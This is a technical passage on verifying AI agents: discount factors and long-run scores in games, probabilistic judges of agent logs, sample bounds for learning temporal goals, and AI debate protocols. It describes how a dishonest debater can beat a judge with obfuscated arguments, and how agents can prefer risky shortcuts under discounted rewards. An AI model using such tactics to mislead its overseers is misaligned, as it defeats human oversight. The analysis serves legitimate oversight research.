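To prove the bound, we add W to every weight so that none is negative, and let the first player use a memoryless strategy that is optimal for the average. Against the best reply, the play follows a path into a loop, with at most n moves in the path and loop together. Compared with receiving the loop's average at every step, waiting up to n moves reduces the discounted score by at most a fraction n(1 − γ). After the shift, the average is at most 2W, so the loss is at most 2n(1 − γ)W. The same argument for the second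 player gives the bound in the other direction.

Zwick and Paterson then set γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W), which puts the discounted value within 1/(2n²) of the loop's average weight. That average is a fraction with denominator at most n, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so rounding the discounted value to the nearest one gives the exact average.

For the agent with ten positions and weights up to 1,000, γ is 0.99999975 and the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is 4 million steps. The error is at most 0.005, which is less than half the gap between different loop averages (at least 0.011). The first 4 million steps carry only about 63% of the total discount weight, so a judge who watched a play would need about 18 million steps to determine a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

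A horizon of four million steps is enough to recover the exact value, but the agent can find a winning strategy with a much shorter one. Every loop average in this example is at least 1 or at most −1, so the discounted value has the correct sign once 2n(1 − γ)W is less than 1. This requires a horizon of just over 20,000 steps. Any memoryless strategy that is optimal for the discounted score then wins wherever the agent can win, which follows from applying the same bound to the game that remains once that strategy is fixed.

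For games without random moves, a formula from Allamigeon and colleagues gives a horizon of about 1.85 million steps for Blackwell optimality with these values of n and W. This bound grows exponentially with the number of positions and reaches about 1.4 billion steps for 20 positions. If the strategy only has to be optimal for the average, a horizon of 8n³W is enough, which is 64 million steps for 20 positions. Blackwell optimality is more demanding because it also compares temporary gains and losses, which do not affect the average.

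Later accounts of these reductions contain errors that matter in practice. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011) gives the condition on the discount factor as γ ≥ 1 − W/(4n³), with W wrongly in the numerator. In the example, this would allow γ = 0.75. An agent that leaks once and then answers forever would then score 0.25 × (−1,000) + 0.75 × 100 = −175, although it meets the goal. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (2011) states that the discounted and mean-payoff games have the same optimal strategies. When the discount factor is close enough to 1, every optimal strategy for the discounted game is also optimal for the mean-payoff game, but the converse is false because a strategy that wastes its first ten moves may still have the best possible average.

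The required horizon grows exponentially with the largest priority, d. W is nᵈ, so Zwick and Paterson's horizon is 4nᵈ⁺³. A game with 100 positions and priorities up to 5 would need 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. The corresponding γ takes few digits to write down, so a program that knows the game can still calculate with it, but nobody could observe enough steps to estimate the score.

### Thresholds in games with chance

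Random moves can push the threshold much closer to 1. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) gave a bound that includes a factor of M^(2n²), where M measures the size of the numbers describing the game. Allamigeon and colleagues reduce the exponent to n − 1, where M is now the common denominator of the probabilities. For ten states, weights up to 1,000 and probabilities in tenths, their bound on the effective horizon is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps.

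They also describe a process that really does need a very long horizon. With the same numbers, it amounts to the following choice. An agent can idle at no cost or pay 1,999 to make an attempt. The attempt succeeds only after nine lucky steps in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After a success, the agent earns 1 per step forever. (Subtracting a constant from all the rewards brings them within the limit of 1,000.)

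An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1, so trying has the better long-run average. But a success takes a billion attempts on average, with a total penalty of about 2 trillion. Trying therefore has the better discounted score only if the effective horizon is at least about 2 trillion steps, so an agent with γ = 0.999 would never try.

All these bounds require whole-number rewards and probabilities with a known common denominator. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the number of states alone gives no bound. The designer of an AI agent that deals with customers and websites is unlikely to know any of these quantities.

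### Several discount factors

Letting γ tend to 1 does not remove the need to know the game. Suppose that, for some scoring rule, the discounted scores at γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … approached the correct verdict on every play. A revising judge could read enough steps to estimate each score in turn to within 1/4, and say yes whenever the latest estimate was above 1/2. This judge would eventually settle on the correct verdict on every play, which is impossible for "it answers infinitely often".

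*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2010) covers a class of games that includes both parity and mean-payoff games. It proves that these games are limits of discounted games in which each priority has its own discount factor, which tends to 1 at a rate that depends on the priority. When the factors are close enough to 1, memoryless strategies that are optimal for the discounted games are also optimal for the original game.

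We can think of 1 − γ as the chance that the play stops at the current position. The agent receives 1 if the play stops at a position with an even priority and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1/100 after a leak, 1/10,000 after an answer and 1/1,000,000 elsewhere. An agent that repeats one answer and nine idle marks has an expected payoff of about 0.92, because the play is much more likely to stop at an answer than at an idle mark. An agent that repeats nine answers and one leak has an expected payoff of about 0.08. A few leaks at the start barely change the expected payoff.

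With these fixed chances, the payoff is still continuous, so it must be misleading on some plays. For instance, if an agent leaks once every million steps and answers at all the others, the play will probably stop at an answer before the first leak. To get the verdict right on every play, the chances must tend to zero one after another. First the chance of stopping at an idle position tends to zero while the other two stay fixed, then the chance after an answer, and finally the chance after a leak. Infinitely many leaks, however rare, will outweigh the answers once the chance of stopping at an answer is small enough. If there are only finitely many leaks, the last limit removes their effect.

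The order of the limits matters because if the chance after a leak tended to zero first, the payoff of the agent that leaks every million steps would tend to 1, even though it leaks infinitely often.

### Scores that depend on the long run

A judge can drop discounting and use a score that depends only on what happens in the long run. Two such scores are the *upper limit* of a sequence, which is the largest value it keeps returning to or approaching, and the *lower limit*, which is the smallest. These scores can express all five running goals, including those that no discounted threshold can.

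| Per-step score | Condition on the play | Goal | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an answer, 0 otherwise | upper limit is 1 | it answers infinitely often | Π₂ |
| 0 for a leak, 1 otherwise | lower limit is 1 | it leaks only finitely often | Σ₂ |
| 1 for an answer, 0 otherwise | upper limit of the average is at least 0.9 | its share of answers keeps returning to 90%, or arbitrarily close | Π₂ |
| 1 for an answer, 0 otherwise | lower limit of the average is at least 0.9 | in the long run at least 90% of steps are answers | Π₃ |

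The drawback is that a finite log no longer limits the score in any of these four cases. Boker and colleagues give average response time as an example. After any log, the long-run average could still be any non-negative number or infinite, so a judge can never refute a claim that it is at least or at most some number. The average can be infinite even when every request gets an answer, for instance if each wait is longer than the one before.

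With averages, it is also unsafe to judge a play by its parts. Bouyer and colleagues consider blocks of n steps worth +1 followed by n + 1 steps worth −1. Repeating any one block forever gives a negative average. Playing the blocks in order for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an average of 0, because the single extra loss in each block matters less as the blocks grow. An agent that needs an average of at least 0 therefore passes with this play, even though every block in it would fail if repeated forever. This cannot happen when two players use memoryless strategies on a finite board, since the play then repeats a single loop.

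*Discounting the Past* (2021) studies a score that gives the most weight to recent steps. Each step's score is added to a running sum in which the current step has weight 1, the previous one γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The final score is the lower or upper limit of these sums. If each answer scores 1 and everything else 0, the sum is at least 1 at every answer and decays towards zero after the last one. So for any γ between 0 and 1, the upper limit is at least 1 exactly when the agent answers infinitely often. This score also ranks the late agent above the early one at γ = 0.99. But a judge who sees a sum near zero cannot tell whether another answer will come.

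Boker and colleagues prove that every long-run score is the smaller of a safe score, which a judge can follow step by step, and a *live* score, which it cannot. This generalises Alpern and Schneider's decomposition of goals. The safe score can be the limit of the best final result still possible after each step. Suppose the service agent's log marks crashes, and its score is its long-run share of answers if it never crashes and 0 if it does. The best possible result is 1 until a crash and 0 afterwards, and a judge can report this after every step. The live score is the long-run share of answers with crashes ignored, and no finite log restricts its value.

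## Being right with high probability

The judges so far had to be right on every play, even those that almost never happen. A judge that may occasionally be wrong can do much more, provided it knows how likely each play is.

### Almost every play

A probability distribution over plays is determined on every Borel goal by the probabilities it assigns to finite prefixes. For any such distribution, any Borel goal P and any ε > 0, some clopen goal C agrees with P except on a set of plays with probability below ε. If there are only finitely many marks, C depends on a fixed number of steps, so a judge can read that many steps, rule by C, and be wrong about P with probability below ε.

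To prove this, call a goal approximable if it has such a C for every ε. Clopen goals are approximable, and so is the complement of any approximable goal. Let P be the union of approximable goals P₁, P₂, …. For large enough n, the first n goals cover all of P except a part with probability below ε/2. Approximating each of them to within ε/(2n) adds at most ε/2 to the error, so P is approximable. Every Borel set can be built from clopen sets using complements and countable unions, so every Borel goal is approximable.

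Suppose that half of all service agents are sound and answer with probability 0.2 at every step. The other half start the same way but have a 1% chance of breaking at each step, after which they never answer again. The goal is to answer infinitely often, which no one can confirm or refute from a finite log. A judge can still be right with high probability by reading 1,000 steps and approving the agent only if the last 50 contain an answer. This rule rejects a sound agent with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. It can approve a faulty agent only if the agent is still working after 950 steps, which has probability 0.99⁹⁵⁰, or about 0.00007. The judge is therefore wrong in fewer than one run in 20,000.

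### Credences that converge

A judge who never stops can compute, after each step, the probability that the play meets the goal given the log so far. By Lévy's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability, this probability tends to 1 if the play meets the goal and to 0 if it does not, except on a set of plays with total probability zero.

The law follows from the approximation result. For any ε > 0, there is a clopen C that disagrees with P with probability below ε², and some finite number of steps N settles whether the play is in C. From step N onward, if C and P agree on this play, the judge's credence in P is off by at most its credence that they disagree. The credence that they disagree is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A nonnegative martingale that starts at x reaches λ with probability at most x/λ. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability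 in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) uses this bound for supermartingales. Here the martingale starts below ε², so it reaches ε with probability below ε. The judge's credence in P therefore stays within ε of the truth from step N onward, except with probability below ε + ε². Since ε can be as small as we like, the credence converges to the truth with probability 1.

For example, suppose an agent with no leaks so far leaks at step n with probability 1/(n + 1)². At the start, its chance of never leaking is 1/2. After n clean steps, this chance rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 99% after 99 steps and tends to 1.

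A judge who says yes whenever its credence is above 1/2 settles on the right verdict on almost every play, even for the 90% goal. An adversary can still defeat this judge, as it can defeat every revising judge on that goal, but the judge assigns probability zero to the set of plays on which it fails.

The judge's credence still converges to the truth when its distribution is not exactly right, provided that distribution is a weighted mixture of several candidates and the true one has positive weight. This is because any set with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the true distribution. The law gives no time by which the credence will be close to the truth.

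### When the adversary moves second

The number of steps the judge needs depends on the distribution. If faulty agents break with probability one in a million per step instead of 1%, 99.9% of them are still working after 1,000 steps. The judge who checks the last 50 steps approves nearly all of them, so is wrong about almost half of all agents.

For any goal that is not clopen, a deterministic judge that always stops is wrong on at least one play, and an adversary who knows the judge's rule can choose a distribution that gives this play probability 1. A randomised judge that stops with probability 1 on every play can lower the worst-case error from 1 to 1/2, but no further, because its probability of approving is a continuous function of the play, like a discounted score.

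### How many clean steps are enough

If the service agent leaks with the same probability h at every step, regardless of what happened before, it completes n steps without a leak with probability (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Leak probability per step | Chance of 1,000 clean steps | Steps needed to see a leak with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 29,956 |
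| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 2,995,731 |

An agent that leaks with probability h = 0.001 at each step is certain to leak eventually, but a judge who approves after 1,000 clean steps will approve it 37% of the time. If the judge knows that h is either zero or at least 0.001, 2,995 steps are enough to catch an unsafe agent with 95% probability. Without a lower bound on h, no fixed number of steps is enough, because the probability of n clean steps, (1 − h)ⁿ, tends to 1 as h tends to 0.

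After n clean steps, the judge can be 95% confident that the leak rate h is below about 3/n, since a higher rate would probably have produced a leak by then. But the probability that the agent will never leak depends on what the judge believed beforehand. If half of all agents have h = 0 and the rest have h = 0.001, then 2,995 clean steps raise the judge's credence that the agent will never leak from 50% to 95%. If the rest have h = 0.000001 instead, the same number of clean steps raises it only to 50.1%.

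For some language-model agents, h = 0 is unrealistic. Suppose a model has fixed weights, reads a limited amount of text at a time and gives every token a nonzero probability at each step. If it runs forever, it will eventually write any given piece of text with probability 1, including a secret. A developer can add a gate or stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask how likely a leak is over the agent's working life. To keep that chance below 1% over a million steps, h must be below about one in 100 million, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million test steps without a leak. Safety cases for debate also use error rates over a deployment.

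### Learning in an unknown environment

A reinforcement learner usually starts out knowing the states and actions of its MDP but not the transition probabilities, which it can learn about only by trying actions. A goal is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm must do this within a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions.

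*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable with polynomially many samples exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is met. These are again the clopen goals, and none of the five running goals is clopen.

The proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose the service agent has a stuck request and two tools. Each use of a tool has an effect with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the first environment, tool A's effect is to resolve the request, and tool B's is to delete it, so the agent can never answer. In the second, the effects are swapped. In either environment, an agent that keeps using the right tool answers with probability 1.

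Until a tool has had some effect, both environments produce the same data, so the learner's policy can be nearly optimal in at most one of them. After N attempts, the chance that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

The bound is 2,302 attempts for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. It grows without limit as p tends to 0, so no fixed number of attempts is enough for every p.

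Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL goal that is not clopen. Each such goal has a play that repeats some loop forever, and a fixed continuation that reverses the verdict however many times the loop has run. If the goal is "it answers infinitely often", the loop is an answer and the continuation is endless idling. The two environments can be built around this play, with one rare transition that leads to success and another that leads to failure. For clopen goals, the problem reduces to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms exist for that problem.

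Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms on a pair of environments like this, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. They describe this growth in required samples as exponential, although their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. Since p is unknown in practice, a developer cannot tell how many samples an environment requires.

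### Turning goals into rewards

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that safety goals and reachability goals (getting to a target state at least once) are not PAC-learnable. They also studied translations from goals into rewards, which would let developers use standard learning algorithms. They required that a translation not depend on the transition probabilities, and that every policy that is optimal for the rewards also be optimal for the goal.

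Discounted rewards cannot do this for all LTL goals, even when a reward machine assigns them. Alur and colleagues also allow reductions that change the environment, as long as the learner can simulate the new environment by sampling the old one. Even these reductions cannot guarantee that a policy that is nearly optimal for the discounted rewards is nearly optimal for a safety or reachability goal.

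A designer who doesn't know an agent's chances of success can't tell whether the discount factor γ is high enough to make the agent prefer a reliable method to a gamble. Suppose the agent earns 1 for its first answer, discounted at γ = 0.99 per step. It can take a shortcut that answers at the next step half the time and otherwise prevents it from ever answering, or it can keep trying a method that works with probability q at each step. The second method eventually answers with probability 1, but if q is below about 0.0099, the shortcut has the higher expected score.

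In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues instead turn the goal into a *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton, which may have to guess when to enter its final phase but makes no guesses after that. The agent makes the guess as one of its actions. Earlier researchers had taken rewards directly from another type, the Rabin automaton, and Hahn and colleagues found cases in which this failed.

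In their method, the play ends with a small probability each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, and the agent then receives 1. Suppose the goal is to answer infinitely often, and each answer ends the play with probability 1/1,000. An agent that answers forever receives 1 with probability 1, but one that answers 1,000 times and then idles forever receives 1 with probability 63%. The idling agent therefore outscores an agent that has a 60% chance of answering forever and otherwise never answers, even though the idling agent has no chance of meeting the goal. A smaller ending probability corrects this ranking. For every finite MDP, some ending probability makes the optimal policy correct, but Yang and colleagues note that this value depends on the MDP's transition probabilities.

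Small ending probabilities also make the agent wait a long time for its reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewards that avoid this delay and shows that they amount to a discounted score with a biased discount. Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁, while every other state gives none and multiplies later rewards by γ₂. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, an agent that answers at step 1 and every 100 steps after scores 0.91, close to the maximum of 1.

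At any fixed setting, such scores are PAC-learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove this for every continuous score on plays with finitely many states and actions. For any given error ε′, there is a number H such that the first H steps of a play determine its score to within ε′. The learner can therefore replace everything after step H with a fixed continuation and solve the resulting finite problem. They conclude that a policy within ε′ of the best for this problem is within 2ε′ of the best for the original score. The bound should be 3ε′, because the replacement can lower the best policy's score by ε′ and raise the chosen policy's score by the same amount, but choosing a smaller ε′ repairs the proof.

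If a program can compute the score to any accuracy, the learner can also be a program. The theorem also covers reward machines with discounting. But its general method treats every history of length H as a separate state, so the number of samples it needs can be very large. Continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability, but Yang and colleagues give an example showing that it is not necessary.

A developer can have a sample guarantee for a discounted substitute at a fixed setting, but not for the original goal, which the substitute matches only in the limit.

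### Guarantees that need one more number

PAC guarantees for the original goals are possible again if the learner knows a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. With this bound, never seeing an event in repeated trials is evidence that it is impossible. If p_min is 0.001 and an action taken 2,995 times in the same state has never caused a leak, the learner can be 95% confident that it never will. Brázdil and colleagues used such a bound in 2014, as did Ashok and colleagues in 2019. Within a fixed time budget, the 2019 algorithm also reports how far its policy may be from the best, although the reported gap can be 1, which carries no information.

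Other algorithms require a bound on time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* describes one algorithm that needs to know the mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and another that needs the recurrence time, roughly how long it takes to revisit the states it will keep visiting. In 2024, Svoboda and colleagues used a bound on the expected distance to the target. All these assumptions limit how long an important event can stay hidden, but developers usually have none of these numbers.

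### Learning in the limit

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved in 2024 that a learner who knows none of these numbers can still converge to the best policy. The proof uses the paper's translation of goals into long-run averages with a reward machine. Rewards without memory would fail if, for example, a car had to visit a petrol station exactly once, because visiting once and then staying at home would earn the same long-run average as never leaving home.

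The reward machine in the paper records every transition seen so far. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a loop that seems to meet the goal, and 0 otherwise. If the loop does not meet the goal, then with probability 1 the agent will eventually encounter the transition that breaks it. The machine's size can be exponential in the size of the problem.

The learner then solves discounted problems for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onward, every successful round returns an optimal policy. The paper gives no bound on when this happens, and none is possible without further assumptions.

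Later work has mostly changed what we can say about convergence. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the average-reward approach for tasks that have no natural end. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) combines recurrence goals with constraints and leaves the other ω-regular goals to future work. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes defining a suitable reward as a crucial obstacle.

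In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) use no rewards and instead guess p_min. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 2⁻ᵏ and aims for an error and a failure probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Each stage's guarantee holds once 2⁻ᵏ is no larger than the true p_min. Because there are finitely many memoryless policies, there is a gap between the best value and the next best, and any policy whose error is smaller than this gap must be optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. Palasamudram and colleagues contrast this with a regret guarantee from Majumdar and colleagues (2025), which allows non-optimal policies to be returned infinitely often.

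The algorithm handles only reachability goals, but every ω-regular goal can be reduced to one. When an automaton for the goal runs alongside the environment, the set of states from which the agent can meet the goal with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. The agent then has to maximise its chance of reaching one of those states.

Palasamudram and colleagues say that the final stage depends only on the gap between policies, but by their own definition it also depends on p_min. For 10 states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, their lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which would put the final stage at 193. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one benchmark, the Dining Philosophers problem, the learner had the right policy long before it could show this, because the upper and lower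 bounds on the policy's value started to converge only at around stage 16.

### Certifying an agent from samples

A judge may want to check an existing agent instead of training a new one. Akshay and colleagues ask whether samples can show that an agent reaches a target with probability 1 from every state. Their certificate for this is a *ranking supermartingale*, which gives each state a non-negative value whose expectation falls by at least a fixed amount at each step outside the target. They argue that no number of samples that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is enough to learn or check such a certificate.

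Their three-state example does not quite prove the claim about learning. The agent starts in state 0 and may have to pass through state 1. From there it moves to the target with a tiny probability at each step. Under their definition, the values 2, 1 and 0 are a valid certificate however small that probability is, so a learner could guess them without taking any samples.

Using two environments repairs the proof. In both, the agent moves back and forth between two rooms, one of which has an exit to the target that opens with probability p on each visit. The environments differ only in which room has the exit. A valid certificate must give that room a lower value than the other. Until the exit opens, the samples don't show which room has it, so any certificate the learner proposes is wrong in at least one of the environments. This gives the same bound as for the two tools, log(2δ)/log(1 −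 p). Someone checking a proposed certificate has the same difficulty.

When p_min is known, Akshay and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate. If B is the largest of these expected numbers of steps and η is the total error in the estimated probabilities, the certificate is valid in the real environment whenever η < 1/B. The number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with D, the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target.

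The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the learner estimates that the agent answers with probability 0.01 at each step, but the true probability is 0.005. Then B = 100 and η = 0.01, so the condition fails. But the certificate is still valid, because the expected number of steps falls by 0.5 per step in the real environment. Akshay and colleagues tested seven environments and found that the condition failed in three, but the certificate was valid in all seven. In one environment with 100 states, B was 10,667, so the condition required η below 0.0001, but the certificate was valid with an error of 0.01.

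They leave open whether the exponential amount of sampling is necessary. It isn't if the judge can sample from any state directly. Whether the agent reaches the target with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, and p_min limits how long it takes to find them all. With 100 states and p_min = 0.001, about 14,500 samples from each state reveal every possible transition with 95% probability. The judge can then build a certificate from each state's distance to the target, weighted so that each step closer outweighs the worst possible setback. If the judge can only run the agent from its starting state, some states may be so hard to reach that the judge still needs an exponential amount of sampling.

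## Where the horizon enters actual AI debate protocols

Most AI debate protocols fix the number of rounds in advance. They differ in what else they assume to be finite, how much the judge reads, and when the debaters receive points. These differences determine how well a protocol works for long computations, late refutations, and long deployments.

### Halving a long computation

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which drops the 2018 theory's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater does little more work than it takes to run the disputed computation once, and the judge does far less. The computation may call on human judgement, for example to decide whether a contract clause is clear.

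Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after a million steps, and Bob disagrees. The debate then goes as follows:

- Alice states the contents of the program's memory after 500,000 steps.
- Bob says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second.
- They divide that half in the same way, and continue until a single step is left.
- The judge carries out that step and checks whether it gives the result Alice claimed.

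Twenty rounds are enough, as in the debate about counting primes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The halving also works for the same reason as in that debate, since Bob can trace a false answer to a faulty step and a truthful Alice passes the final check. In the published figure, the two halves are mixed up, so the debate continues with the half Bob has not challenged. The judge reads about 20 descriptions of the memory, asks for at most one human judgement and gives one verdict at the end.

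Alice needs only an upper bound on the length of the computation to name a midpoint, because a program that finishes early can stay in its final state. A loose bound adds few rounds, since a bound of a billion steps takes 30 rounds and a trillion takes 40. Without any bound, the debaters could first bid for one, as in the threshold debate about the aeroplane. If the program ran for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the debate would need only 3,322 rounds, but no debater could ever run the program, so the practical limit is the debaters' computing power rather than the number of rounds the judge can follow.

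Human judgements also vary from person to person. In a second version of the protocol, Alice goes through the computation one step at a time and estimates the probability of each result. Both debaters contribute random numbers, so neither can control which result the debate continues with. Bob can stop the debate at any estimate he disputes, and the judge then polls human raters about that step alone. For example, if Alice leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning, she might estimate that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study.

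The size of this poll does not depend on the length of the computation, but it does depend on K, a number that limits how much changes in the raters' answers can affect the result. If no rater's probability of saying yes changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. Even at K = 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million samples for the disputed step, though a tighter proof might need fewer. K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of that number. For a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000.

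### How little the judge has to read

A judge with random access to a full written computation doesn't need the halving, because Bob can point directly to a faulty step. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how many bits such a judge must read, counting bits of the question as well as the debate. If a circuit of s logic gates can answer the question, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a million gates, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob disputes and 3 give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. They also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or 20 for a million-bit question.

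A judge's reading limit also limits how long a useful debate can be. If a judge reads at most ℓ bits, the decision can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions in the question and transcript combined, even if each bit determines where the judge looks next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the debaters can skip any round the judge never looks at, which leaves at most 2^ℓ rounds. An endless transcript would therefore not help a judge with a fixed reading limit.

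A judge who chooses positions at random can read even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge can read a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is, and still be right with high probability. This does not contradict the log₂ n limit, because the bits their judge reads from the question are not counted.

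Their result is harder to apply to human judgement. The proof belongs to a family of methods that encode a computation so that any error shows up in many places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the main theorems about such proofs fail when the computation includes calls to a black box, and debate theory usually treats human judgement as a black box.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to work through the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check. It would take less work to break a claim into a few subclaims, choose one, break that one down, and so on. But a dishonest debater can exploit this method by breaking an easy question into hard ones.

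Suppose x is the product of two different large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the range that contains the factor. After six such rounds, the chance that his range still contains it is one in a million.

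This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments. Both debaters know that Alice's argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Under the usual rules, Alice wins.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task from finding the mistake to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

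Alice, the prover, starts by answering the question, and Bob, the estimator, states a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four parts:

- Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into subclaims.
- Bob states probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
- A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives a truth value for each subclaim, and hence for the current claim. Alice gains points if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
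- Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

In the example with the prime number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% probability of being true. Suppose a human could immediately check the claim Alice chooses. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so her expected gain is zero. She can expect to gain points only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is.

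Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has estimates that she can't distinguish, on average, from the truth. He needs more computing power than Alice to produce them. In the proof, his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each step of the argument has to use only a few subclaims.

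Under the new rules, Bob can attack an honest Alice's true claim by putting slightly low probabilities on many of her subclaims, with no single probability far enough off for her to gain much by pointing it out. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. If the conclusion is a majority vote and two-thirds of the votes support it, ρ is about 4 however many votes there are. If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

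The earlier version got this definition wrong by using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Stability is needed only for Alice to win when she is right. If the only argument she can find for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim.

The difference in reward between honest and dishonest answers can be very small. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can guarantee an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough for this difference to matter. In the proof, his work grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), about 17 million in this example, on top of the factor for the number of subclaims.

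### How many judgements a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or chooses a subclaim at random for the next round. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim.

Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is called the *fractional block sensitivity*, and it plays the role of ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

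For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the conclusion needs a majority. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn it, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The weights total about 3.9, and if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 26% chance of choosing a paper that Alice has misrepresented. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so each paper has a weight of 1 and the total is 50. With a limit of ρ = 4 on the total, Alice would lose for relying on such a narrow majority.

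Over d levels, one run exposes a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this bound is 1/1,024, so about 3,070 runs are enough to expose a false answer with 95% probability. A single loss is conclusive, because an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses. If each step has 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

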